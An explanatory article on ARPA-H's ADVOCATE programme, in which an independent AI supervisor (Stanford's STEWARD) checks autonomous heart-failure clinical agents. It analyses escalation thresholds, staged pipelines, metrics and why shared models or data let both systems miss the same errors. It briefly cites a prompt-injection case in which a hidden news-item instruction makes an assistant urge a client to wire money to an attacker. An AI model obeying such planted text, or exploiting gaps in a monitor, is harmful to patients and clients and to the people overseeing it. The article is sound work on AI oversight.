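# Independent AI supervisors for autonomous clinical AI agents, and why the two must be kept technically separate

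## Clinical agents, supervisory agents and the programme that pairs them

A clinical agent is an AI system that assesses a patient and takes or proposes clinical actions, some without a clinician's prior approval. It may answer a question about swollen ankles, order a blood test or raise the dose of a drug. A supervisory agent, or supervisor, is a second AI system that checks the clinical agent's inputs and outputs. It can allow an action, hold it or send it to a clinician. Developers pair the two so that software does some of the checking that doctors and nurses do today, and the clinical agent can act alone more often.

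The main attempt to build such a pair is ADVOCATE (Agentic AI-Enabled Cardiovascular Care Transformation), a programme of the Advanced Research Projects Agency for Health (ARPA-H), a research funder inside the US Department of Health and Human Services. ARPA-H called for proposals in January 2026 and announced six winning teams that September. Pennic (2026), in *ARPA-H Awards UpDoc Up to $9.2M to Lead ADVOCATE Autonomous Clinical AI*, described it as the first federal health research programme meant to produce an autonomous clinical agent authorised by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices in the United States. The programme depends on one AI system being able to catch another's mistakes. This works only to the extent that the two systems do not make the same mistakes for the same reasons, which depends largely on how separate they are.

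### Advice and action

Ordinary decision support software reads the record and suggests a change, such as a higher dose. A doctor compares the suggestion with the chart and decides whether to sign the prescription. If the doctor does nothing, the dose stays the same. A clinical agent may use identical medical reasoning, but it sends the new dose to the pharmacy unless something stops it.

Some products already fall between these two arrangements. Updoc, which now has an ADVOCATE award, earlier obtained FDA clearance for a system that adjusts insulin doses automatically but, as Pennic reports, only within the constraints of a prescription. A doctor approves the limits once, and the software adjusts the dose within them.

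ARPA-H wants to go much further. At a government webinar, Haider Warraich, the cardiologist who manages the programme, described a technology that can "essentially do everything a clinician can do over the phone" (quoted in TechTarget's *Inside HHS's AI push*). The call for proposals, ARPA-H's *Innovative Solutions Opening for Agentic AI-Enabled Cardiovascular Care Transformation (ADVOCATE)* (2026), lists tasks the agent should do autonomously, including managing prescription orders, changing existing prescriptions, and lower-stakes work such as nutrition support and moving appointments. A clinician would "prescribe" the agent to a patient, and the healthcare organisation in charge would decide which pre-defined activities it may carry out.

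An agent's autonomy therefore depends partly on how each health system configures it. In the same document, ARPA-H says it aims to move beyond the current practice of having clinicians approve model outputs before any action is taken, but it expects health systems to require that approval in high-risk scenarios. These statements are consistent if approval becomes the exception, but the arrangement then depends on how well someone identifies the high-risk scenarios.

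The case for making approval exceptional is about capacity. Atman Health (2026), another of the winning companies, puts the number of Americans with heart failure at about 7.7 million and cites an analysis from 2024 in which 1,454 of the country's 3,143 counties had no practising cardiologist. An agent whose every output waits for a signature does little about that shortage, as some simple arithmetic shows. Suppose a clinician has 20 hours a month for reviewing an agent's proposals, each patient generates four proposals a month, and each proposal takes five minutes to check. The clinician can cover 60 patients, however fast or capable the agent is. If only one proposal in twenty needs a human look, the same 20 hours cover 1,200 patients. The figures are invented, but the relation behind them is general:

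patients covered = review time ÷ (proposals per patient × minutes per proposal × share of proposals reviewed)

Better software may reduce review time slightly, but the large gains come from reducing the share of proposals that a human reviews. If a clinician reviews only one proposal in twenty, the other nineteen reach the patient without any clinician having seen them. Something has to pick out the one that needs review, and ARPA-H gives that job to the supervisor.

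TechTarget's *ARPA-H selects 6 teams for agentic cardiovascular AI program* contrasted the September awards with experts' continuing insistence on human oversight. The capacity argument does not resolve that concern, because it shows that human approval of every action would take too much staff time but leaves open whether a machine can safely decide which actions need approval.

### One patient and one dose

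A hypothetical patient, a 71-year-old woman, has heart failure, meaning her heart pumps too little blood for her body's needs. She lives in a county without a cardiologist and talks to her clinical agent by phone. Her treatment uses four classes of drug. According to Atman Health, patients start these drugs at different times and increase the doses over months, with checks of kidney function, other blood results and blood pressure at each step.

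The agent proposes a higher dose of one of them, spironolactone. This drug makes the kidneys retain potassium, as does poor kidney function, and together they can raise potassium in the blood enough to disturb the heart's rhythm. Rahul Deo, Atman's chief medical officer, says that a single wrong adjustment in heart failure can put a patient in the emergency department with high potassium, kidney injury or an arrhythmia. His company has reason to stress that danger because it sells a remedy, but the pharmacology is well established.

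Her blood pressure and symptoms both favour increasing the dose, but whether that is right depends on her potassium and kidney results and on how recent they are. She should get the higher dose if last week's potassium was normal and her kidneys are stable, but not if her potassium was already high. If her last blood test was in the spring and a stomach bug has since left her dehydrated, the record isn't enough to decide, and it is sensible to order a new test before changing the dose.

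Caution can also leave patients undertreated. Atman reports that in major patient registries only about 1 percent of eligible patients were on target doses of at least three of the four drug classes. A system that never raised a dose would avoid causing high potassium that way, but it would leave this woman as undertreated as most patients are now. ARPA-H therefore asks for a supervisor that weighs the risks of both action and inaction.

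### What the supervisor does with her case

Before the proposed dose can go to the pharmacy, the supervisor reviews what the patient told the agent, the data the agent used and the action it proposes. It may let the prescription through, hold it, or escalate it, which means sending the decision to a human clinician before it takes effect. If the supervisor lets the higher dose through when the patient's potassium was already high, that is a missed error. If it flags the increase when her results were recent and normal, that is a false alarm, and a clinician spends five minutes confirming that the agent was right.

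To count missed errors and false alarms, evaluators need a decision to treat as correct in each case. This reference judgement usually comes from clinicians who review the case, and it can be wrong. Two cardiologists may disagree about a borderline potassium value, and a reviewer who sees the same mistaken laboratory result as both agents will probably agree with them.

ARPA-H also wants the supervisor to contribute to post-market monitoring, the checking of a medical product's safety and performance after it has gone into use, for both regulators and the hospital. This task is slower, but it can protect many more patients than holding one unsafe prescription does. For example, the supervisor might notice that since a software update in March, the agent has begun to accept old potassium results across several hundred patients. Finding such a pattern requires records of cases in which no single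 decision looked alarming. In ADVOCATE, the same software stops individual actions and supplies evidence about the agent's overall record.

Both agents will start from a foundation model, a large model that a developer has pre-trained on broad data and that others use to build more specialised systems. ARPA-H ruled out proposals to develop a new foundation model for either agent. This is sensible financially, since training one would cost many times the whole budget. However, it also means that otherwise unconnected teams may build on the same model or closely related ones, and their agents may inherit the same gaps in medical knowledge.

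### What ARPA-H asked for

The solicitation of 13 January 2026 divides the work into three technical areas. Teams in the first build the clinical agent for cardiovascular disease, which ARPA-H calls the "CVD agent". Teams in the second build the supervisor, which must be disease-agnostic, meaning it can also supervise clinical agents that treat other conditions. Health systems in the third supply patient records for development, connect both agents to their electronic health records and clinical workflows, and later run the studies that compare the clinical agent with usual care.

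ARPA-H amended the document twice before the deadline. SamSearch's *Agentic AI-EnableD CardioVascular CAre TransfOrmation (ADVOCATE) Innovative Solutions Opening (ISO)* (2026), a copy of the government's contract notice, dates the changes to 5 and 23 February. The first amendment barred any organisation bidding as a health system from also bidding to build either agent, whether as lead, subcontractor or member of a joint team. In January ARPA-H had wanted a clinical agent for chronic cardiovascular disease, including care after a heart attack. The second amendment narrowed this to heart failure only, as Apadula explains to prospective bidders in *ARPA-H’s ADVOCATE Program*.

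ARPA-H's *ADVOCATE Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* gives the target population as people who have heart failure with reduced or preserved ejection fraction, which is the share of blood in the heart's main pumping chamber that leaves it with each beat. The heart squeezes too weakly in patients with a reduced fraction, while in the others it squeezes well enough but typically fills poorly. One answer on the same page still quotes the January wording about heart attacks. The supervisor's remit was not narrowed along with the clinical agent's, and ARPA-H tells bidders that the supervisor will benefit from a wider range of patient data than heart failure alone provides.

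The bar on health systems keeps the organisations that run the final studies from testing their own products. Clinicians who work for a bidding health system may still advise a team that builds an agent, as independent consultants, if the bidders disclose the conflict of interest and, where necessary, plan how to manage it. ARPA-H set a less strict rule for the two agents. One organisation could bid for both, but only with separate and "technically independent" proposals.

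According to Apadula, Amendment 02 also made a high degree of automation a primary consideration in judging proposals for both agents. ARPA-H answered a bidder's question by saying that "more automation is preferred". Bidders therefore had a reason to leave fewer decisions to clinicians, and each decision that clinicians no longer make adds to what the supervisor has to get right.

### The six teams

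ARPA-H announced the awards on 9 September 2026. Three companies will build clinical agents, and their designs differ in ways that matter for supervision.

At Atman Health, a large language model interprets records and talks to patients by telephone and chat, while a separate rule-based engine makes the treatment decisions. The company says the engine contains more than 9,000 explicit clinical criteria and 6,900 titration profiles, which are schedules for stepping doses up or down. Given the same inputs, the engine always produces the same answer, and a cardiologist can read the logic behind each recommendation. Updoc similarly uses a language model for the conversation and a rules system written by clinicians to check every proposed action against approved protocols before it goes ahead. Pennic reports that Microsoft, OpenAI and NVIDIA support Updoc's work.

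Tempus AI will extend Olivia, its health app for patients, with continuous monitoring that switches to deeper clinical analysis when it detects a meaningful change. Tempus (2026) promises care "without direct human intervention". It plans to monitor the data from electronic health records and home heart-rate monitors together, and to have the agent manage symptoms, medications, virtual rehabilitation and scheduling.

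Explicit rules remove one kind of error, but an agent can still apply a correct rule to the wrong value. In the case of the woman on spironolactone, Atman's engine might contain a sound rule about potassium, but it relies on a language model to interpret the record and supply the potassium value. If the model picks up the spring result and misses that it is months old, the engine will apply the rule to an outdated value, and its log will show no fault. A supervisor would have to check the record to catch the error, because one that only checked whether the agent had followed its protocol would pass the prescription.

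Stanford University alone will build the supervisor. Its design works in stages, from filters that use little compute to flag unusual cases up to an auditing agent that uses more compute and writes out its reasons. The supervisor has to work with three clinical agents, each from a different company, whose internal designs Stanford did not choose. This is a fair test of whether a supervisor can be independent of any particular clinical agent. However, any blind spot in Stanford's supervisor will affect the oversight of all three.

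Duke University and Kaiser Permanente, a large US health system and insurer, will handle deployment. Duke's part covers five health systems and rural sites that use the Epic and Oracle (formerly Cerner) record systems. Duke's clinical research institute, the DCRI, describes the wider purpose as a national framework for assessing AI-enabled clinical tools in real-world settings. Kaiser Permanente covers 21 medical centres and more than 260 clinics, all using Epic. Kaiser will begin in shadow mode, in which an agent works on real cases but nobody acts on its output, and then move to pragmatic randomised trials, which test a treatment in everyday care.

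None of the six organisations leads a team in more than one area, so no organisation is contracted to check its own work. This separation does not extend to the foundation models, patient records or clinician feedback, which the teams may well share. The health systems, for example, are to supply records to the builders of both agents.

ARPA-H has committed up to $33.7 million in the first year, out of $62.7 million for the whole programme, so more than half the money may be paid out before the first decision about which teams continue. Some recipients have published the maximum value of their awards: $9.2 million for Updoc, $9.5 million for Tempus and $16 million over three years for Kaiser Permanente, which will test agents but not build any. In January ARPA-H estimated that the programme could save $55 billion a year in healthcare costs. In September it estimated savings of $28 billion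 a year for the heart failure population alone. Both estimates assume that the programme succeeds.

### Thirty-nine months of building and testing

Under the solicitation, the programme lasts 39 months, divided into three contract periods. The September announcement gives the length as four years, perhaps because ARPA-H's timeline covers thirteen quarters and the last one falls in a fourth year.

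| Period | Months | Main work | How ARPA-H tests the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phase 1A | 1–12 | Teams build prototypes, with first trials by patients and clinicians around month 6 | Outside study from month 9, on synthetic data and simulated patients |
| Phase 1B | 13–24 | Teams join the agents to hospital record systems and prepare their FDA submissions | Outside study from month 21, with people using the agents and cardiologists as the comparison |
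| Phase 2 | 25–39 | Health systems deploy the agents that remain | Randomised studies of the clinical agent against usual care |

If the programme's timeline began with the awards, the first selection falls in September 2027, the second in September 2028, and the programme ends in December 2029. ARPA-H can drop teams at both selections, based on the outside studies, its own assessment and the money available. The companies must apply for FDA authorisation within 24 months. Atman has said the most about its preparations. In November 2026, Atman Health (2026) named an advisory board that includes Robert Califf, who twice ran the FDA. Califf listed "continued monitoring once it is in use" among the conditions such a system must meet.

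ARPA-H's Phase 1A targets for the clinical agent are that at least 85 percent of its actions are appropriate and its serious error rate stays below 5 percent. By the end of Phase 1B, the targets are 95 percent and 3 percent. The agent must also be non-inferior to cardiologists in diagnosis, treatment, reasoning and empathy, meaning that any shortfall must be within a margin fixed in advance. ARPA-H's table of targets does not give this margin or specify whether the error rate is per action, conversation or patient.

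If the 3 percent target counts actions, an agent that only just met it could make close to 3,000 serious errors in 100,000 actions and still qualify for deployment. A cardiologist's error rate on the same cases might be no better, which is the point of the comparison. But an agent serving a large health system might take 100,000 actions in a few weeks, far more than a busy cardiologist could. ARPA-H's plan makes sense only if a large share of the remaining errors is caught before reaching patients, and under the programme's own goals, something other than a clinician would do most of that work.

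In Phase 2 the health systems randomly assign patients to the agents or to usual care and record hospitalisations, emergency visits, cardiovascular deaths and serious adverse events. Because the supervisor will run throughout, a good result would reflect the combined performance of the clinical agent, the supervisor and the clinicians who receive escalated cases, and would not show how the clinical agent performs without the other two.

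For the two earlier studies, ARPA-H wanted a party with no stake in any team, so it contracted the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory, which does much of its work for the US government. The laboratory will carry out independent verification and validation, meaning tests by a body that built neither system and does not answer to those who did. Under the solicitation, it follows the teams from the kickoff meeting, makes virtual site visits, tests the agents on edge cases and finishes each study within two months. The results help decide which teams stay in the programme. Three companies are competing on the clinical agents, but ARPA-H has funded only one supervisor team, at Stanford, though it had expected to fund several and that some might drop out. The laboratory can therefore measure Stanford's supervisor against the programme's targets, but not against a rival from within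 the programme. If Stanford falls short in September 2027, ARPA-H will have to choose between a weak supervisor and none.

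## How a supervisory agent checks a clinical decision

Stanford has named its supervisor STEWARD, for Safety, Trust, Evaluation and Watchdog for Embedded Agentic Care Delivery. Vuong (2026), in *Project seeks to create oversight for AI use in healthcare*, reports that the team received $14.9 million from ARPA-H, more than the published maximum for Updoc or Tempus. Professors Akshay Chaudhari (radiology), Euan Ashley (medicine) and Roxana Daneshjou (biomedical data science) lead the project, and their partners include the University of Washington and OpenAI. Pennic reported that OpenAI also works with Updoc, so the supervisor and one of the agents it watches may share some weaknesses.

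Public descriptions of STEWARD's design are only a few sentences long, but ARPA-H's solicitation details what any supervisor in the programme must do. This account of how STEWARD would treat a particular prescription is therefore partly inference. The hypothetical 71-year-old woman with heart failure is a useful test case because her agent's mistake looks ordinary. Suppose that in September the agent proposes raising her spironolactone from 12.5 to 25 mg a day, citing a normal potassium level of 4.4 mmol/L. The laboratory measured that level in April, and the week before the proposal she told the agent by phone that she had been ill with a stomach bug.

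### What the supervisor receives and judges

ARPA-H requires continuous checks of inputs and outputs, which here means the phone call and the prescription. The supervisor also needs the woman's medical record.

A supervisor with access to the record may still look at the wrong part of it. Zabolotnii, Holinko and Antonenko (2026), in *From Black-Box Confidence to Measurable Trust in Clinical AI*, separate static context, such as diagnoses and allergies, from dynamic context, such as recent events and messages. They point out that clinical information goes out of date at different rates. The woman's diagnosis is still as reliable as it was in April, but her potassium result is less so. They also warn against giving a model the whole archive, because old details can obscure a recent signal. A short summary, however, may leave out the phone call.

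ARPA-H wants the supervisor to assess accuracy, uncertainty, acuity and risk. Checking accuracy means checking the agent's reasoning as well as its data. The agent copied the potassium value correctly, but the result is five months old, so it doesn't show that her potassium is normal now. There may also be several acceptable treatments. A cardiologist might order a blood test and then raise the dose, or leave the dose alone and adjust another drug first. Ashley told Vuong that the team therefore concentrates on "the smaller number of potential wrong answers". This means STEWARD doesn't have to find the best treatment, but someone still has to decide when an unusual choice is wrong.

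Uncertainty concerns how much confidence the evidence supports. The agent's tone is a poor guide to this, since language models can state weak conclusions fluently. One alternative is to run several models on the same case and see how far they agree. Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) lists earlier work co-authored by Chaudhari on an Ensembled Monitoring Model, which is meant to show radiologists how far to trust each AI prediction. STEWARD might reuse the idea, though that is a guess. It would be harder to apply to drug treatment, where two models can recommend different plans that are both acceptable. Agreement can also mislead. If every model reads the April potassium result and none reads the phone transcript, they will all approve the higher dose.

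Acuity is how urgently the patient needs attention. Breathlessness that has slowly worsened over a month can usually wait until the next day, but waking at night unable to breathe cannot. ARPA-H also asks the supervisor to check whether the clinical agent gave a task to the right member of the clinical team. A nurse can arrange the woman's blood test, but a dangerous potassium result needs a doctor straight away.

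The last item, risk, includes the risk of doing nothing. Suppose the woman reports that she has gained three kilograms in four days, a common sign of fluid buildup, and the agent replies with advice about salt. The advice may be correct, but she needs a clinician or a change of treatment. A supervisor that ran only when the agent proposed an action, such as a prescription, would never examine this case. To catch it, the supervisor has to compare what the patient said with what the agent failed to do, which is a good reason to monitor the inputs too, as ARPA-H insists.

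### Passing, escalating and switching to safe mode

For a single action, ARPA-H describes two outcomes: the action proceeds, or the supervisor routes it to a clinician. A simple model shows what the choice depends on. Let *p* be the probability that the action is wrong, *H* the harm if a wrong action reaches the patient, *D* the harm from delaying a correct one, and *C* the cost of a clinician's review. If the clinician always recognises a wrong action, escalation is better when

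*p* × *H* > *C* + (1 − *p*) × *D*

which rearranges to

*p* > (*C* + *D*) ÷ (*H* + *D*)

Take a dose increase for which *H* is 100, *D* is 2 and *C* is 1, in arbitrary units. The supervisor should escalate once the chance of error exceeds about 3 percent. For moving an appointment, with *H* at 2, *D* at 0.5 and *C* still at 1, the threshold is 60 percent. The model is an illustration and does not come from ARPA-H, but it shows why different kinds of action need different thresholds. Awkwardly, urgency makes the supervisor less likely to escalate. If the patient is deteriorating and *D* rises to 30, the threshold for the dose increase rises to about 24 percent, because waiting for a reviewer has become dangerous. Getting urgent cases to a clinician faster is a better remedy than escalating less often, because it lowers *D* again.

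In *ClinGuard*, Wu, Nagori and colleagues (2026) describe a checker that varies its thresholds in this way. They designed it at Duke to govern AI agents that coordinate care, for example by arranging a place in a nursing facility for a patient leaving hospital. Co-author Robert Califf also advises Atman Health. ClinGuard's default confidence threshold is 0.9, which hospitals adjust for each task and level of risk. Medication changes need a higher threshold and low-risk administrative drafts a lower one. Some rules are fixed for every hospital, including one that forbids approval when uncertainty is unresolved.

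ClinGuard has four possible verdicts: approve, revise, veto and escalate. "Revise" would suit the woman's case, because the checker could return the prescription with an instruction to obtain a new potassium result first, without involving a clinician. ARPA-H's solicitation describes no equivalent, and without one the supervisor would have to send a clinician many problems that the agent could fix itself. ClinGuard is stricter about high-risk clinical orders, which it keeps as drafts until an authorised clinician signs them, whereas ADVOCATE is meant to make such signatures the exception.

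Safe mode applies to the clinical agent as a whole. ARPA-H wants the supervisor to watch for declines in the quality of the agent's clinical reasoning and, when necessary, to trigger a "hard-stop analysis" and move the agent into safe mode. The solicitation does not specify what the agent may still do in safe mode. A plausible version would let it answer simple questions and pass on reports of urgent symptoms, but not change prescriptions. The supervisor would order the switch to safe mode through a remote control link, which creates additional risks.

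Safe mode cannot hand all the agent's work to people. If an agent takes 10,000 actions a week and each needs five minutes of a clinician's time, the hospital suddenly has 833 hours of extra work, enough for about 21 full-time clinicians. It will have to postpone most of those actions, and some patients will wait for treatment they need. Suspending only the affected tasks would do less damage. In Wu and colleagues' design, the system earns autonomy separately for each type of task and can lose it the same way. If a software update led the agent to accept old potassium results, the hospital could stop it from raising doses of drugs that affect potassium but let it keep booking appointments.

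### Stanford's three stages

ARPA-H describes STEWARD, the Stanford design, as a "compute-escalating pipeline" of outlier filtering, rule-based screening and a deep-research auditing agent, which gives a rationale that people can inspect for each claim. Vuong describes the stages somewhat differently. STEWARD first checks that the patient's information and the clinical agent's recommendation are comparable to clinical trial data, or uses past decisions and guidelines where no trial data exist. It then verifies the information behind the recommendation, including medical history, dosage and drug interactions. Finally, it thoroughly evaluates the clinical agent's reasoning and treatment decisions and provides feedback.

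The two accounts are compatible if the outlier filter measures how much a patient or recommendation differs from those in trials and past practice. Such a filter would readily stop a prescription for 250 mg of spironolactone instead of 25 mg. It would probably pass the woman's prescription, because a step from 12.5 to 25 mg is routine for someone with her condition. Trials often exclude people with severe kidney disease or several other illnesses, so a filter based on trial data could repeatedly flag their treatment even when it is sound.

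The second stage applies rules. ClinGuard is again the more detailed example, and its five checks, which run in sequence, can be adapted to the woman's prescription:

1. Does the agent have permission to change this drug for this patient?
2. Does every claim point to a source, so that the potassium value leads back to a dated laboratory result?
3. Does the proposal meet the hospital's policies, such as a recent blood test before a dose increase?
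4. Is the order complete and consistent, with a dose, a start date and a follow-up test?
5. How risky is the action, which person is responsible for it, and does someone have to sign?

The third check would catch the error if the hospital had a rule for how recent the blood test must be. A rule about the potassium level alone would let the prescription through, because rules catch only the failures that someone has foreseen and expressed in a form a machine can check. Kumar and Jha (2026) argue in *The Missing Layer* that such gaps are common in the oversight of AI agents. In their illustration, an attacker hides an instruction in a news item that a financial firm's AI assistant is summarising, and the assistant drafts an email recommending that a client wire money to the attacker. The logs record each step, but nobody has written a rule against using text from news sources to produce recommendations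 to clients.

Expressing medical judgement in that form is slow. Wu and colleagues give the example of haemodynamic instability, or failing circulation. A hospital can use a measurable stand-in, such as a mean arterial pressure below 65 mmHg for more than 15 minutes. "The patient has recently been unwell" is harder to define, and the evidence for it may exist only in a phone transcript. ClinGuard can use a language model to extract such facts, but it treats a low-confidence extraction as uncertainty and sends the proposal back or escalates it.

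The deep-research agent has the best chance of catching the woman's case. It can separate the argument for the higher dose into claims and look for evidence on each. An audit might look like this invented example:

| Claim behind the prescription | What the audit finds | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Her potassium is 4.4 mmol/L | The laboratory result matches but dates from April | Out of date |
| Her kidney function is stable | The latest result also dates from April | Not established |
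| She has had no recent illness | She mentioned a stomach bug on the phone last week | Contradicted |
| Guidelines support 25 mg a day | They do if recent blood results allow it | Condition not met |

A clinician who receives this table can go straight to the missing blood test, whereas a score of "72 percent unsafe" would leave them to search the chart. The table also makes the supervisor's mistakes easier to find, since anyone can open the April result and check the date. But the rationale is still a model's output, and it may omit the claim that matters most. If the audit had no row for recent illness, a reviewer could verify every row without learning about the stomach bug.

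Chaudhari told Vuong that it is "usually harder to be an artist than to be the critic", and that STEWARD is mostly the critic. In Fierce Healthcare's *The Trump administration is creating clinical AI agents*, Warraich, who runs the programme, called the supervisory agent the more difficult piece. They may both be right, since checking a dose against a known potassium level is easier than planning a patient's treatment, but building one checker that works for any disease and with agents designed by other companies is much harder. If the agent's mistake was to overlook information, the checker also has to repeat much of the agent's work to find the mistake.

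### Cost and speed

Each stage of checking takes more time and computation than the last. An outlier filter can compare a few numbers with stored patterns in a fraction of a second. Rules also take little computation to run, though clinicians and engineers have to write and maintain them. A research agent may read years of notes, a phone transcript and several guidelines, and it calls a large language model at each step.

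To limit costs, Zabolotnii and colleagues recommend cheap models for sorting, mid-range models for broad screening and the most capable models for selected doubtful or risky cases. Suppose, with invented prices, that these three stages cost a tenth of a cent, one cent and one dollar per action. Running the third stage on 10,000 actions would cost $10,000, while running the first two on all of them and the third on only the 1,000 most doubtful would cost $1,110. People then review only the cases that remain unresolved or carry high stakes. The researchers argue that going directly from a mid-range model to human review would overload the reviewers with false alarms.

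This saving makes the pipeline less safe if the research agent checks only the actions that earlier stages forward. If those stages forward 90 percent of serious errors and the research agent detects 95 percent of the ones it receives, the pipeline catches 0.90 × 0.95, or 85.5 percent. If the research agent detected 97 percent, the earlier stages would still have to forward about 98 percent of serious errors for the pipeline to catch 95 percent. The research agent can, however, correct false alarms from the earlier stages. If they flag 10 percent of correct actions and the research agent clears nine in ten of those, clinicians see false alarms on only 1 percent of correct actions.

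The woman's prescription is an ordinary dose for an ordinary patient and breaks no rule unless someone has written one about the age of blood tests. In a strict sequence, it might never reach the only stage equipped to find the mistake. Stanford could avoid this by sending certain actions to the research agent whatever the earlier results, such as every increase in a drug that can raise potassium. It may already plan to, but the two public descriptions don't explain how cases move between stages. Each kind of action treated this way reduces what the pipeline saves.

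ARPA-H also requires the supervisor to respond in under 3 seconds in Phase 1A and under 1 second in Phase 1B. An agent that searches records and medical literature usually needs longer, often minutes. STEWARD could place a hold on the prescription within a second and deliver its verdict later. That would work for a dose increase, which can easily wait ten minutes, but a patient describing chest pain needs a faster reply. In urgent conversations like this, the fast stages may have to decide alone, even though mistakes there can do the most harm.

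### What ARPA-H's targets measure

The solicitation gives these targets for the supervisor:

| Measure | Phase 1A | Phase 1B |
|---|---|---|
| Ability to ascertain the clinical agent's accuracy | >85% | >95% |
| Recognition of high-quality treatment recommendations | >85% | >95% |
| Quantification of the hallucination rate (how often the agent invents things) | >85% | >95% |
| Determination of uncertainty | >85% | >95% |
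| Determination of acuity and intervention risk | >90% | >97% |
| Evaluation of how the agent assigns tasks to staff | >90% | >97% |
| Response time | <3 seconds | <1 second |
| Clinicians' acceptance score, out of 100 | >80 | >90 |
| Quality of summaries for the clinical team, out of 100 | >80 | >95 |

The first line, "Ability to ascertain accuracy," is the most important and the hardest to interpret, because it does not separate missed errors from false alarms. ARPA-H's table lists this measure twice with identical values, probably by mistake. Bidders would have learned far more from separate lines for missed errors and false alarms.

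The distinction matters because serious errors should be rare. Suppose that 3 percent of the clinical agent's actions are seriously wrong and evaluators score the supervisor by the share of actions it classifies correctly. A supervisor that approved every action would score 97 percent, exceeding the 95 percent target without catching a single error. Evaluators could prevent this by using a test in which half the actions were wrong, where the same supervisor would score 50 percent. But that test would not show how many false alarms to expect in a hospital. ARPA-H expects its outside evaluator and the health systems to help develop the measures, so they could still report the two rates separately.

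A test can also fail by leaving out harmless cases. Wu and colleagues discuss an earlier demonstration in which software called Sentinel Agents monitored messages between AI agents and intercepted all 162 staged attacks. The demonstration included no harmless messages, so the software's false-alarm rate is unknown, and a program that blocked every message would have scored just as well. Wu and colleagues built their own worked examples for ClinGuard on past hospital records, and they do not claim that it improves safety or reduces workload in live care.

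### Ten thousand actions

A clinical agent that just meets its Phase 1B limit gets 3 percent of its actions seriously wrong. In 10,000 actions, that is 300 serious errors and, if all the others are correct, 9,700 correct actions. One possible reading of ARPA-H's target is that the supervisor must catch 95 percent of the errors and pass 95 percent of the correct actions. A supervisor that did so would catch 285 errors and miss 15. It would also flag 485 correct actions, so 37 percent of its 770 flags would be right.

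The general formula for the share of flags that are right is

(*s* × *e*) ÷ (*s* × *e* + *f* × (1 − *e*))

where *e* is the share of actions that are wrong, *s* the share of errors the supervisor catches and *f* the share of correct actions it flags. The result changes a great deal with the assumptions:

| Actions seriously wrong | Errors caught | Correct actions passed | Missed errors | False alarms | Flags that are right |
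|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 85% | 85% | 75 | 1,425 | 23% |
| 3% | 95% | 95% | 15 | 485 | 37% |
| 1% | 95% | 95% | 5 | 495 | 16% |
| 3% | 95% | 99% | 15 | 97 | 75% |

The first row applies the Phase 1A targets in the same way. The third row shows that a better clinical agent makes the supervisor's flags less reliable. There are only 100 serious errors to find, but the supervisor still raises 495 false alarms. Clinicians would then see that the agent was right in five out of six flagged cases, even though patients were safer than before. In the last row, the supervisor passes 99 percent of correct actions, and three-quarters of its flags are right. A 95 percent target does not distinguish between the two designs because both meet it, although one produces five times as many false alarms as the other.

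If 3 percent of the agent's actions are wrong and the supervisor correctly classifies 95 percent of both right and wrong actions, it flags 770 of every 10,000 actions, or 7.7 percent. Clinicians need about 64 hours to review those flags at five minutes each, and they spend 40 of those hours confirming that the agent was right. At this flag rate, the clinician with 20 review hours a month could cover about 780 patients instead of 1,200, which is still 13 times as many as by checking every action. If clear rationales cut each review to two minutes, the 770 flags would take about 26 hours.

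No clinician sees the other 9,230 actions before they reach patients. Of these, 15 are seriously wrong, or about one in 615, compared with one in 33 without a supervisor. In Vuong's report, Ashley describes STEWARD as an assistive tool that gives physicians more time for specialised decisions, and the researchers do not plan for it to automate the medical process. For the 9,230 actions that pass, however, its verdict is the last check before treatment. The figure of 15 assumes that the supervisor catches the agent's typical mistakes as reliably as any others, which may be optimistic if both systems tend to fail on the same cases.

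Reviewers also make mistakes, and they make more after a long run of false alarms. If clinicians wrongly dismiss one in ten of the 285 correct flags, another 28 or 29 serious errors reach patients, nearly twice as many as the supervisor missed. Wu and colleagues propose tracking how often staff override the supervisor. When that rate exceeds a set ceiling, the hospital tests a new threshold in shadow mode and adopts it only after clinicians have reviewed the results. The review is necessary because a high override rate may mean either that the supervisor flags too much or that tired clinicians have stopped reading the flags. In the second case, a looser threshold would let more errors through.

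## What independence between the two systems can mean

The estimate of 15 missed errors in 10,000 actions depends on the 95 percent catch rate being accurate. An evaluator can measure a catch rate by planting a wide range of mistakes in test cases, but in use, some of the agent's own mistakes will have causes that also mislead the supervisor. Suppose that 40 of the agent's 300 serious errors come from a shared cause and the supervisor misses all 40. If it catches 95 percent of the other 260, it misses 53 in total.

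The lower estimate depends on error independence, the condition that the supervisor is no more likely to err on a case because the clinical agent erred on it. In symbols:

P(both misjudge a case) = P(agent misjudges it) × P(supervisor misjudges it)

If each system misjudges 5 percent of cases, both are wrong in 25 cases out of 10,000 when their errors are independent, and in 500 when they misjudge exactly the same cases.

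Independence is of little use without accuracy. A supervisor that approved or rejected prescriptions at random, with equal probability, would make errors independent of the agent's, but it would pass about half of the dangerous prescriptions. Patients need a supervisor that is usually right and whose remaining errors fall on different cases from the agent's. Developers can't guarantee this directly. They can only separate the things they control, such as owners, staff, models and data, and then test whether the two systems' errors differ.

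### What developers can separate

Separate ownership and funding help keep the supervisor strict. Suppose the company that sells the clinical agent also controls the supervisor, and hospitals complain about false alarms. The company would gain from loosening the alarm threshold, because that would please its customers and let each clinician cover more patients. A separate owner with its own budget has less reason to loosen it, although the hospital that pays for the supervisor may also want fewer flags.

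A separate development team matters because engineers carry their assumptions from one system to the next. If the same team builds both systems and believes that a potassium result stays valid for six months, its clinical agent will accept a patient's April result in September, and so will its supervisor. A separate team might have set the supervisor's limit at three months.

A shared foundation model is a less visible link between the two systems. Trimethoprim, a common antibiotic for urinary infections, can raise potassium, and taking it with spironolactone can be dangerous. If a foundation model gives this interaction too little weight, a clinical agent and a supervisor built on it may both let a patient take the two drugs together. This can happen even if two companies built the systems without any contact with each other.

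Training data can pass on the habits of ordinary care, such as the low doses in the registries that Atman Health cites. A clinical agent trained on such records may treat those doses as normal, and a supervisor trained on the same records would then not flag the agent's failure to raise a dose. Clinicians' feedback can have a similar effect if the same few doctors rate the answers of both systems.

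The supervisor's information at the time of decision is separate from the agent's if the supervisor looks things up itself. In the woman's case, a supervisor that reads only the agent's summary sees a normal potassium of 4.4, and would have to open the laboratory record to see the date of that result.

Independence can mean that the two systems run on separate infrastructure, including servers, networks and data feeds. If both agents take laboratory results from one feed and it stops, neither has current values. A crash of the supervisor alone is also dangerous if the clinical agent treats a missing response as approval, because the agent then continues prescribing unchecked.

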